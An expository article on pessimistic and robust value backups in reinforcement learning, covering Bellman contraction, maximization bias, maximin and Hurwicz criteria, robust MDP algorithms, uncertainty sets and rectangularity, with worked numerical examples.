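# Pessimistic and robust value backups in reinforcement learning under model uncertainty

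## Values, backups and uncertain models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take over a series of steps. Many of its methods estimate the value of each situation, which is the reward still to come. They compute these values by working backwards, because the value of a situation depends on the values of those that follow it. A *backup* is the update that carries value back one step. An ordinary backup uses a single model of where actions lead. A pessimistic or robust backup allows for error in that model, usually by taking the least favourable model consistent with the evidence, and sometimes by mixing the least and most favourable.

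### The ordinary backup and why it converges

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, rewards, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which may use the whole history and may randomize. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent starts there and follows the policy.

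To find the best values one can start from any guess $V_0$ and update every state by

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big].$$

Each action's score is its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the current values of the possible next states, and the highest score becomes the state's new value. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this update a Bellman backup. Value iteration applies it to all states repeatedly.

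It is not obvious that this should settle down, since each round computes guesses from other guesses. The reason it does is that the backup is a *contraction in the maximum norm*. The maximum norm measures the distance between two value functions by their largest disagreement at any state. Take two value functions that differ by at most $d$. Their averages over next states, with the same probabilities, also differ by at most $d$, because the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Discounting cuts the gap to $\gamma d$, and taking the best of several actions cannot widen it again. So one backup brings any two value functions closer by a factor of at least $\gamma$. The optimal value function $V^*$ is the one function that a backup leaves unchanged, and therefore

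$$\max_s |V_k(s) - V^*(s)| \le \gamma^k \max_s |V_0(s) - V^*(s)|.$$

If an agent stays in one state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step, the value of that state is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting from zero, $k$ backups leave an error of exactly $10 \times 0.9^k$, so it takes 44 backups to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 459, which is why problems with $\gamma$ close to 1 are slow to solve.

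The agent can tell when to stop without knowing $V^*$. Grand-Clément shows that once a further backup changes no value by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, every value is within $\epsilon$ of the optimal value, and a policy that acts greedily on these values loses at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that bound is $18\epsilon$, so small errors in the values can lead to noticeably larger losses in the policy's return. At the exact fixed point, choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state, and no policy that remembers the past or randomizes can do better. The proof uses the contraction property and monotonicity, which means that raising the next states' values never lowers the result of a backup. These are also the two properties to look for in any substitute backup, such as the robust one, which replaces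 the average over next states with the lowest average given by any model under consideration.

### Chance and ignorance

A small decision problem illustrates the difference between kinds of uncertainty. At one state, an agent can choose Safe, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or Risky, which gives no immediate reward but one step later gives 10 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, so the value of Risky is $0.9 \times 10p = 9p$, which is higher than that of Safe when $p$ exceeds 5/9, about 0.56.

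Suppose first that the agent knows that $p$ is 0.6. All values start at zero. The first round of backups gives the winning state a value of 10 and the starting state a value of 5, because only Safe appears to give any reward at that point. The second round carries the 10 back to the starting state, which raises the value of Risky to 5.4, and the values then stop changing. The agent should choose Risky. It may still end up with nothing, but that is chance within a known model, and the expected value already accounts for it.

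Now suppose the agent knows only that $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, with 0.6 as its best estimate. The estimate is the *nominal model*, and the interval is an *uncertainty set*, the set of models the agent treats as possible. Such an interval could come from 15 successes in 25 trials, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.79 by the usual normal approximation. Suilen, Badings and colleagues point out in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that an MDP assumes exact transition probabilities, whereas an agent that learns from data has only estimates with statistical error.

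Chance averages out over many plays, so an agent that takes Risky a thousand times will earn close to $9p$ per play. Ignorance about $p$ does not average out, because a low true value, such as 0.4, reduces the expected earnings of every play. Information can remove this ignorance, but even perfect information about $p$ would leave the chance in each play unchanged. The "worst case" also depends on which of the two is meant. Risky's worst outcome is 0, but its value under the worst model in the set is 3.6, the expected earnings at $p = 0.4$. Its value under the best model is 7.2.

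One option is to put a probability distribution on $p$ itself, which treats ignorance about $p$ as another source of chance. In a single choice only the mean of that distribution matters, so a uniform distribution over the interval again gives 5.4 and favours Risky. The alternatives below are for someone who thinks there is too little evidence to support any such distribution. Another option is to shrink the interval. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, discusses a proposal to rank one action above another only when its lowest expected value exceeds the other's highest and, when the ranges overlap, to accept a lower confidence level until they separate. With the twenty-five trials above, the confidence level would have to fall to about 35% before the whole range for Risky lay above 5, and few people would consider that a reason to choose Risky.

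### Maximizing over noisy estimates

An agent that backs up its estimates as if they were true tends to overestimate value. Suppose the true $p$ is 0.5, so that Risky is worth 4.5 and Safe, worth 5, is the better choice. The agent tries Risky ten times and uses the observed success rate as its estimate of $p$. This estimate is correct on average, but the agent prefers Risky only when at least six of the ten trials succeed. That happens about 38% of the time, and its estimate of Risky's value then averages 5.97. As a result, the larger of Safe's 5 and the estimate for Risky averages 5.37, although the true maximum is 5.

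*Maximization bias* arises because the maximum of several noisy estimates is never below any one of them. Its average is therefore at least the largest of their averages, and is higher whenever noise can change which action has the highest estimate. More actions make the bias worse. If ten actions are each truly worth 5, and their estimates have independent errors that are equally likely to be +1 or −1, the highest estimate is 6 with probability 1,023/1,024.

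Backups then pass the excess on. Q-learning, a standard method for learning from sampled transitions, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and Murphy gives its update as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The maximum runs over estimates, so an overestimate at $s'$ becomes part of the target for the state before it. If each maximum along a long chain adds a bias $b$, the total approaches $b/(1-\gamma)$, ten times $b$ at a discount of 0.9. Contraction offers no protection here, because it guarantees convergence to the fixed point of whatever update the agent applies, biased or not. Pessimism therefore has a purely statistical use as well, quite apart from any taste for caution: a downward correction can offset an upward error.

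### Criteria for a one-off choice

Decision theorists worked on choice without probabilities long before anyone built it into a backup. Applied to the example, their rules draw on these numbers:

| | $p=0.4$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.8$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Risky | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

*Maximin* means choosing the action whose worst case is best. Here that action is Safe, with a worst case of 5 compared with 3.6 for Risky. Sniedovich traces the rule to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory of the 1940s and notes that it dominates modern robust optimization despite persistent criticism. The opposite rule, *maximax*, means choosing the action whose best case is best. That action is Risky, with a best case of 7.2 compared with 5 for Safe.

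In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave maximin over models a foundation in preferences. Their theorem concerns a person who ranks acts, which are functions from states of nature to lotteries over outcomes. If the ranking satisfies a short list of axioms, there are a utility function $u$ and a closed convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that the person ranks each act $f$ by

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP,$$

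its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in $C$. Most of the axioms are the familiar ones, such as transitivity and continuity. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion: someone indifferent between two acts finds a mixture of them at least as good as either.

That axiom is appealing because mixing acts can provide a hedge. A mirror image of Risky, which pays 10 exactly when Risky pays 0, has its worst case at $p = 0.8$, where it is worth 1.8. A fair coin toss between Risky and its mirror image is worth 4.5 whatever $p$ is, more than the worst case of either. The independence axiom of ordinary expected utility rules out any such gain, because it requires that mixing two acts with the same third act never change their order. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with a constant act, which cannot serve as a hedge.

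The theorem gives limited support to robust planning because it derives $C$ from a person's preferences and does not guarantee that $C$ contains the true distribution. An engineer who chooses an uncertainty set for a robot has to justify that set separately.

Maximin can also be absurdly timid. Pittarelli compares an action with expected utility somewhere between 4.8 and 6.0 with another between 4.7 and 950. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of hundreds to secure a tenth of a unit. The *Hurwicz criterion* softens this by scoring each action with a weighted average of its extremes,

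$$H_\alpha(a) = \alpha \times \text{worst} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best},$$

where the *pessimism weight* $\alpha$ runs from 0 (maximax) to 1 (maximin). In Pittarelli's case the second action wins for every $\alpha$ below 944/944.1. In the running example Risky scores $3.6\alpha + 7.2(1-\alpha) = 7.2 - 3.6\alpha$, which equals Safe's 5 at $\alpha = 2.2/3.6$, or about 0.61. A more pessimistic agent takes Safe and a less pessimistic one takes Risky. The switching point depends on the set as well as on temperament. If the agent could narrow $p$ to between 0.5 and 0.7, it would move to about 0.72, so an agent with $\alpha = 0.65$ would change its choice without changing its attitude.

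The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the rule in February 1951 in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, according to M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog. Hurwicz stated the rule for utilities in different states of the world. The version used here weighs expected values under different models, a generalization that Pittarelli traces to a suggestion in another of Hurwicz's 1951 papers. The two versions can lead to different choices. If the rule were applied to Risky's individual outcomes, discounted to 9 and 0, it would switch to Safe already at $\alpha = 4/9$. Readers also need to check whether the weight applies to the best or the worst case. The blog's first post puts the chosen weight on the best case, while the follow-up, M-Phi's *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), describes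 $\alpha$ as the weight on the worst case but multiplies it by the best in the formula.

Hurwicz also argued that only the extremes should count, and M-Phi gives a simplified version of the argument. It assumes that relabelling the possible worlds never matters, that merging two worlds never matters when each option has the same utility in both, and that an option at least as good in every world is at least as good overall. Write an option as its utilities in three worlds, and compare (3.6, 3.6, 7.2) with (7.2, 7.2, 3.6). Each option has the same utility in the first two worlds, so merging them leaves (3.6, 7.2) and (7.2, 3.6), which are equally good because they are relabellings of each other. Since (7.2, 7.2, 3.6) is also a relabelling of (3.6, 7.2, 7.2), the options (3.6, 3.6, 7.2) and (3.6, 7.2, 7.2) are equally good. By the third assumption, changing the middle value to anything between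 3.6 and 7.2 then makes no difference either.

The conclusion is hard to accept because the second of those options is never worse and in one world is twice as good. M-Phi points out that the axioms become inconsistent if they also require such an option to be strictly better. In the example, an action worth 3.6 at exactly $p = 0.4$ and 7.2 at every other $p$ would score no higher than Risky. This result follows from assuming total ignorance, but an agent that has observed twenty-five trials is not totally ignorant. Applying the mixture at every step of a long plan, instead of once, creates further difficulties.

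*Minimax regret*, due to Leonard Savage, chooses the action whose largest regret across the models is smallest. An action's regret under a given model is its shortfall from the best action under that model. Safe's largest regret is 2.2, at $p = 0.8$, and Risky's is 1.4, at $p = 0.4$, so the rule chooses Risky. When the choice is between a sure payment and one uncertain action whose range includes that payment, minimax regret agrees with Hurwicz at $\alpha = 0.5$. Both favour the uncertain action if the midpoint of its range exceeds the sure payment, as it does here, at 5.4.

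With more actions, the two differ. A bet that pays 12 one step later if Risky would have paid nothing is worth 6.48 at $p = 0.4$ and 2.16 at $p = 0.8$. Adding it raises Risky's largest regret to 2.88 and leaves Safe's at 2.2, while the bet's is 5.04. Minimax regret now selects Safe over Risky because of an option that it rejects. Pittarelli notes that maximin and Hurwicz scores do not have this fault. They also suit backups better, since each action's score does not depend on the other actions, while a regret has to be recomputed whenever the set of available actions changes.

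## The worst-case backup for uncertain transitions

A planner can apply maximin throughout a long problem by building it into the backup. Suppose that rewards are known and that $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of next-state distributions the planner treats as possible after action $a$ in state $s$. The *robust backup* is

$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

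For each action, the inner minimization finds the distribution with the lowest average next value. The outer maximization then picks the action with the highest worst-case score. The worst-case backup is the same as the ordinary backup if every set holds a single distribution. In the Safe and Risky problem, it chooses Safe, as maximin does.

Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the problem as a game and proposed variants of policy iteration for both the worst case and the best case. The theory took its present form in 2005. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over when the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that the distribution at each state and action can vary independently of all the others. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control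 of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, proved a duality result that leads to the same algorithm without requiring the sets to be convex.

### Why the values converge

Write $p \cdot V$ for the average of $V$ under $p$. To see that the robust backup is monotone, suppose $V \le W$ at every state and let $q$ be the distribution that minimizes the average of $W$ at some state and action. Then

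$$\min_p p\cdot V \;\le\; q\cdot V \;\le\; q\cdot W \;=\; \min_p p\cdot W,$$

so raising the next states' values never lowers the inner minimum. Discounting, adding the reward and maximizing over actions all preserve the order.

The contraction argument needs a little more care than in the ordinary case, because $V$ and $W$ may have different worst-case distributions. The same $q$ solves the problem. If $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ at every state, then

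$$\min_p p\cdot V \;\le\; q\cdot V \;\le\; q\cdot W + d \;=\; \min_p p\cdot W + d,$$

and exchanging the two functions gives the reverse inequality. The two minima therefore differ by at most $d$, and the rest of the argument is the same as for the ordinary backup. Robust value iteration thus converges from any starting guess to a unique fixed point $\hat V$, with an error that shrinks by a factor of at least $\gamma$ per round.

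Showing that $\hat V$ is the best return the agent can guarantee requires more than convergence. It also requires showing that a policy that acts greedily on $\hat V$ earns at least $\hat V$ under every model in the set. Under any such model, an ordinary backup of $\hat V$ for this policy gives at least $\hat V$, because no model's average can be lower than the minimum over the set. Because backups are monotone, further backups never lower the values, and they converge to the policy's true value under that model, which is therefore at least $\hat V$.

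No policy can guarantee a return above $\hat V$. The minimizing distributions for $\hat V$ at all states and actions can be combined into a single model. Under that model $\hat V$ satisfies the ordinary optimality equation, so even a policy with memory or randomization earns at most $\hat V$. This step needs rectangularity, because without it the combined model might not be in the set. Together, the two halves of the argument give the equality that Nilim and El Ghaoui call perfect duality, which says that the best return one policy can guarantee equals the lowest optimal return under any model in the set.

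Besides affecting speed, discounting can determine whether the environment has a best choice of transition probabilities. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes an undiscounted chain in which the environment picks a number $p$. The process then moves to a goal worth 1 with probability $p$, moves to a worthless sink with probability $p^2$, and otherwise stays where it is. For any positive $p$, the chance of reaching the goal is $1/(1+p)$, which approaches 1 as $p$ shrinks, but at $p = 0$ the process never moves and the value is 0. An environment choosing $p$ to maximize this value therefore has no best choice. With a discount factor below 1, long waits reduce the value, so it no longer jumps at $p = 0$.

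### The inner minimization

The sets differ in how much computation the inner step takes and in the value it returns. For example, suppose an action has three possible next states with values 0, 5 and 10 and nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the nominal expected next value is 6.5.

| Uncertainty set | Least favourable probabilities | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 6.50 |
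| Contamination, 0.2 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.40 | 5.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball, radius 0.08 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 | 4.89 |
| $L_1$ ball, budget 0.4 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 4.50 |
| All distributions | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

An *$L_1$ ball* contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the nominal probabilities sum to at most a budget $\kappa$. Shifting probability $x$ from one state to another uses $2x$ of the budget, so a budget of 0.4 allows a shift of 0.2. The most damaging shift goes from the best state to the worst. If their values differ by 10, this lowers the expected value by $0.2 \times 10 = 2$.

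The general method sorts the next states by value, raises the probability of the worst one by $\kappa/2$ (to at most 1), and takes the same total from the other states, starting with the best. With a budget of 1.2, for instance, it removes all 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, leaving a next value of 1. After the sort, one pass through the list is enough. A general-purpose linear programming solver would also find the answer, but Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for $L_1$-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, put its worst-case running time at roughly the fourth power of the number of states, and the planner has to repeat the calculation for every state and action in every round. Some $L_1$ sets weight the states differently, so that errors in some probabilities use up more of the budget than errors in others. For these, Ho and colleagues start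 from a budget of zero, where the nominal distribution is the answer, and trace how the worst distribution changes as the budget grows. This takes slightly more than linear time.

A *contamination set* mixes the nominal distribution $\hat p$ with an arbitrary one, which gets weight $R$. The worst case puts all of that weight on the state with the lowest value anywhere, so

$$\min_p p\cdot V = (1-R)\,\hat p\cdot V + R\,\min_{x} V(x).$$

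With $R = 0.2$ this gives $0.8 \times 6.5 = 5.2$. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use the formula to make Q-learning robust. After each sampled transition, the target gives weight $1-R$ to the value of the observed next state and weight $R$ to the lowest value in the table. The agent does not need to store a transition model. Wang and Zou prove convergence under the usual conditions on step sizes, with no extra restriction on the discount factor.

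If $R$ is the same everywhere and the contaminating distribution can put its weight on any state, the formula's last term is the same for every state and action. It therefore shifts all values equally and never changes which action is best. The robust policy is the one that is optimal for the nominal model with the discount factor reduced from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-R)$, here from 0.9 to 0.72. This limits the formula's appeal, because guarding against this kind of error makes the agent more short-sighted without teaching it which transitions are fragile.

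A *Kullback-Leibler ball* contains the distributions with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s')\log\big(p(s')/\hat p(s')\big) \le \rho$. Every $p$ in the ball satisfies

$$p\cdot V \;\ge\; p\cdot V + \lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) - \rho\big)$$

for any $\lambda > 0$, because the bracket is never positive there. The distribution that minimizes the right-hand side over all distributions is proportional to $\hat p(s')e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$. Substituting it gives a lower bound for each $\lambda$, and by convex duality the best of these bounds is exact:

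$$\min_{p:\ \mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\rho} p\cdot V \;=\; \sup_{\lambda>0}\Big[-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda} \;-\; \lambda\rho\Big].$$

The planner searches over only one number, $\lambda$, however many next states there are. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 10.2 and the next value is 4.89. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) concluded in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that, with these sets, the robust calculation has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

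### Value iteration, policy iteration and the adversary

Robust value iteration, like ordinary value iteration, is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. *Robust policy iteration* alternates between computing the current policy's worst-case value in every state and switching each state to the action with the best worst-case score under those values. It stops when no switch improves a state's score.

The first step is harder than in the ordinary case, where it only requires solving a system of linear equations. Finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is itself a sequential decision problem, in which an imagined adversary chooses distributions to minimize the return. Ho and colleagues report that when the evaluation is only approximate, the alternation between maximizing and minimizing can cycle forever, and that Condon showed in 1993 that several natural variants do so on some inputs. They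 also note that Kaufman and Schaefer (2013) raised doubts about the convergence guarantees for Satia and Lave's method and for a later method in White and Eldeib's *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994). Kaufman and Schaefer supplied a version with approximate evaluation that provably converges. The *partial policy iteration* of Ho and colleagues extends it to a wider class of sets and keeps the convergence rate $\gamma$.

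Evaluating each policy carefully, as policy iteration does, can save time. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, compared policy iteration with value iteration on robust MDPs they had built to measure how differently two cells of a grid world behave. With 625 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, value iteration took 143 rounds and 333 seconds, while policy iteration took about 7 rounds and 15 seconds. With 10,000 states, value iteration took 5,298 seconds and policy iteration 392. With 160,000 states, policy iteration ran out of memory on its first large linear program, and value iteration reached the two-hour limit. The tests covered three instances of one problem, in Python and with a general solver for every inner minimization, so the ratios are weak evidence about uncertainty sets that have a fast sorting method.

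Because an adversary chooses the worst case, a robust MDP can also be translated exactly into a two-player game. Meggendorfer and colleagues insert an extra state after each state-action pair, where the adversary selects a distribution from the uncertainty set before chance selects the next state. They prove that the game and the robust MDP have the same value for total and long-run average reward, and treat discounting in an extended version. With discounting, the inserted move must not count as a time step, or the planner would discount twice. If linear inequalities define the set, the adversary needs only its corners, because some corner always minimizes the expected value. There can be exponentially many corners, however, so they solve the inner minimization directly, without constructing the game. Their prototype handles models with a million states in under a minute.

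The adversary is a way of computing a minimum, and a robust policy is just as valid when the true model is fixed and not chosen to oppose the agent. With a rectangular set and discounting, an adversary that moves second and chooses again at each visit gains nothing over one that chooses a single model at the start, because the worst model built in the proof above already limits every policy's value to at most $\hat V$.

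### How hard exact solutions are

Approximating the robust value is straightforward whenever the inner step is, because value iteration converges at a known rate. Until recently, it was less clear how hard it is to compute the value exactly. Suilen and Pérez study rectangular sets defined by linear inequalities. They show that deciding whether some policy has a robust value of at least a given threshold is in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The proposed solution is a deterministic policy, and a linear program computes its worst-case value. There is a constraint for each of infinitely many distributions, but duality replaces these with a short finite list, so the program has moderate size. For a fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration solves the whole problem in polynomial time.

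Suilen and Pérez base their lower bound on *parity games*, in which two players move a token around a graph forever and the winner depends on whether the most important label that recurs infinitely often is odd or even. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for these games, although quasi-polynomial ones exist. Suilen and Pérez convert a parity game into a game with discounted rewards, then into a robust MDP whose sets contain every distribution over an action's possible successors. A polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs would therefore settle a long-standing open question. This suggests that such an algorithm is hard to find, but doesn't prove that it is impossible. The lower bound is compatible with the positive result because the reduction needs discount factors that approach 1 as the games grow, while the positive result assumes a fixed discount factor.

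The shape of the uncertainty set also matters. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) look for *strongly polynomial* algorithms, in which the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of states and actions but not on how many digits the probabilities have. They first bound the number of rounds of policy iteration. Suppose the policy's largest shortfall in any state comes from an action whose worst-case score is $g$ below the best. The policy's worst-case value is then below the optimum by at least $g$ in that state and by at most $g/(1-\gamma)$ in any state. Each round multiplies the largest loss by at most $\gamma$, so after enough rounds the loss is below $g$ everywhere and no later policy uses that action in that state. This takes 22 rounds for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Each state-action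 pair can be eliminated only once, which bounds the total number of rounds.

This argument works for any closed set but assumes that the evaluation step can be done. Asadi and colleagues show that, when the discount factor is fixed, evaluation is also strongly polynomial for $L_1$ sets and for sets that bound each probability's error separately. In their tests on four standard benchmarks with up to 256 states, policy iteration took at most a few dozen rounds, several orders of magnitude below the bound.

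With round sets, the worst-case value can be irrational even when the inputs are simple decimals. For example, if the planner limits the Euclidean distance from the nominal distribution to 0.2, the worst next value in the three-state example is $6.5 - \sqrt2$. Comparing a sum of many such roots with a threshold may require very high precision, and since 1976 nobody has found an efficient method that is guaranteed to work. Asadi and colleagues prove that exact evaluation with these sets is at least as hard as this comparison, even when the agent has only one action in each state. This doesn't matter if the planner can tolerate a small error. Dropping rectangularity is more serious, because evaluating even one fixed policy then becomes NP-hard in general, as Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*.

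### What the set guarantees

The practical case for a robust policy is that its robust value is a lower bound on its true value whenever the true model lies in the uncertainty set. This holds for every policy, because the robust value is the policy's minimum value over the set. If the method for building the set from data captures the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$, then the chosen policy earns at least its robust value with at least that probability.

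The planner may choose the policy after looking at the data, because the inequality holds for all policies at once. By contrast, maximizing over noisy estimates tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, call such a lower bound a safe return estimate and note that a low one is useful too, since it may persuade people to collect more data or keep their current policy. But a valid lower bound can be too loose to help choose a policy. If the uncertainty set contains all distributions, the bound holds with certainty, but planning with it usually produces no policy of interest.

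The gap between the robust lower bound and the true value depends on the uncertainty set's size and shape. In the three-state example, an $L_1$ budget of $\kappa \le 1$ lowers the next value by $5\kappa$. These reductions accumulate over repeated backups. If the inner minimization lowers the nominal next value by at most $c$in each backup, the robust value of the whole problem can be up to $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$ below the nominal value, or $9c$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

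The shape of the uncertainty set determines how the loss depends on the spread of next values. For modest budgets, the loss under an $L_1$ ball is proportional to the gap between the best and worst next values. Under a small Kullback-Leibler ball, it is close to $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the next value. This approximation gives a backed-up value of 4.94 in the example, near the exact 4.89. Wang and Zou observe that a contamination set with $R = 0.2$ lies inside the $L_1$ ball with budget 0.4, but describe the larger ball as less conservative. The inclusion implies the opposite, and the example confirms this, with backed-up values of 5.2 for the contamination set and 4.5 for the $L_1$ ball. The radius of 0.08 is the largest for which Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the Kullback-Leibler ball also lies inside that $L_1$ ball.

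The sets differ much more when an event has a nominal probability of zero. If we add a fourth next state, worth −100, that never occurred in the data, the $L_1$ ball can shift 0.2 of probability onto it, which lowers the next value to −15.5. The contamination set gives −14.8. The Kullback-Leibler ball still gives 4.89, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event the nominal model excludes. The first two values are far too pessimistic if the fourth state is physically impossible, but the third is dangerously optimistic if the dataset was merely too small to include it. The modeler therefore has to decide which zero-probability events are truly impossible. For many of their sets, Meggendorfer and colleagues explicitly assume that the possible successors are known and only their probabilities are uncertain.

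Confidence regions are a safe way to fix the size, and usually a wasteful one. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, with $n$ observations of a given pair, Petrik and Russell give the standard $L_1$ radius as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{S A\, 2^{S}}{\delta}}.$$

The bound includes the factor $2^S$ because it must hold for the total probability of every subset of states. With 100 states, two actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 observations of each state-action pair, the radius is still 0.39. If the ranking of states by value were known in advance, only $S$ subsets would matter, and the radius would drop to 0.16.

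Petrik and Russell's main point is that the true distribution need not lie in the set. The floor holds if, at each state and chosen action, the worst average next value in the set is no higher than the true average, with both averages taken over the robust values. In the three-state example, this condition restricts only the mean next value, rather than all three probabilities. Suppose 100 observations match the nominal frequencies exactly. For this single state-action pair at 95% confidence, the $L_1$ region gives a floor of 4.91, while a one-sided bound on the mean gives about 5.86 by the usual normal approximation. Part of the gap comes from the looseness of the $L_1$ inequality, and the rest comes from protecting against value functions that never arise.

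Choosing the set is circular because it should depend on the robust values, which themselves depend on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, starts with a guess at the value function and draws many plausible models from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over models given the data. For each state and action, it computes the average next value under each model, takes a low quantile of these averages, and builds a set just large enough for its worst-case average to be that low. It then solves the robust problem. If the resulting value function is not yet safe, RSVF adds it to the list of value functions the sets must cover and repeats. The set can depend on the resulting value function because the Bayesian analysis conditions on the data, which fixes the value function and leaves only the model uncertain. A conventional confidence statement concerns repeated draws of the data,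 which would change the value function as well. The Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior, however, and a prior that rules out the true model can produce a small set and a lower bound that is too high.

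## Rectangular uncertainty sets and what fails without them

The proof that robust value iteration finds the best guaranteed return combines the worst distributions at all states and actions into a single model. This step is valid only if the uncertainty set contains that model. If it doesn't, choosing the worst distribution separately at each state and action can give a different answer from choosing the worst single model in the set.

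### One worst model, or a new minimum at every step

*Static evaluation* applies the worst case once, to the return of the whole plan. The planner fixes a policy, computes its return from the start under each model in the set $\mathcal P$, and takes the lowest. *Nested evaluation* applies the worst case again at every step, inside the backup. For a *stationary* policy $\pi$, one whose choices depend only on the current state, the nested values solve

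$$V(s) = \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\, \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, P_{sa}\cdot V\big],$$

where $P_{sa}$ is the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose an agent tosses the same coin twice. It receives 10 if the first toss is heads and another 10 if the second is tails, and it knows only that the probability of heads, $p$, lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Without discounting, the expected total is $10p + 10(1-p) = 10$ for every $p$, so the static value is 10. Nested evaluation minimizes separately at each toss, which gives 4 for the first (at $p = 0.4$) and 2 for the second (at $p = 0.8$). Their sum, 6, is lower than the expected total under any single $p$.

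For a stationary policy, the nested value is never above the static one. If we start from the policy's values under any model in the set, a backup that minimizes over the whole set lowers them or leaves them unchanged, and by monotonicity further backups never raise them. They converge to the nested values, which are therefore no higher than the policy's values under that model.

The two evaluations agree if the set is rectangular, a condition that has two forms. In the form used so far, called *sa-rectangular*, every state-action pair is independent of the others. An *s-rectangular* set only requires different states to be independent, so it can link the errors for different actions in the same state. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) developed the theory of s-rectangular sets, and Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, trace the idea to Epstein and Schneider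 (2003). The set in the coin example is neither sa-rectangular nor s-rectangular, because the same $p$ governs two states.

With either form, the minimizing distributions from all states again combine into one model in the set. Under that model, the policy's values equal its nested values, so its static worst-case values can be no higher than the nested ones, and the two are equal. The same model is the worst in the set for that policy from every starting state.

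### When randomizing helps

Linking the uncertainty about different actions within a state gives the agent a reason to randomize. For example, the fair coin toss between Risky and its mirror image is worth 4.5 for every $p$. The same $p$ governs both actions, so the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. An sa-rectangular set with the same ranges would allow $p = 0.4$ for Risky and $p = 0.8$ for its mirror image. The coin toss would then be worth only 2.7, the average of the two worst cases, and the agent would do better to choose Risky.

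The same reasoning applies to every sa-rectangular set. The worst distribution for each action doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses that action, so the score of a randomized choice is an average of separate worst-case scores. That average can't exceed the best of them, so an optimal policy can be deterministic. With an s-rectangular set, the backup has to solve a small zero-sum game in each state, in which the agent picks a mixture of actions and the adversary picks linked distributions for all of them. Grand-Clément shows that if a state's distributions can vary in $d$ dimensions, the agent never needs to mix more than $d + 1$ actions there. If they depend on a single unknown $p$, two actions are enough. The optimal probabilities can still be irrational. In one of his examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the optimal probability of the first action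 is $\sqrt3 - 1$.

If an s-rectangular set is closed and *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its models, some stationary policy guarantees as much as any policy with memory. Without convexity, a policy with memory can guarantee much more than any stationary policy.

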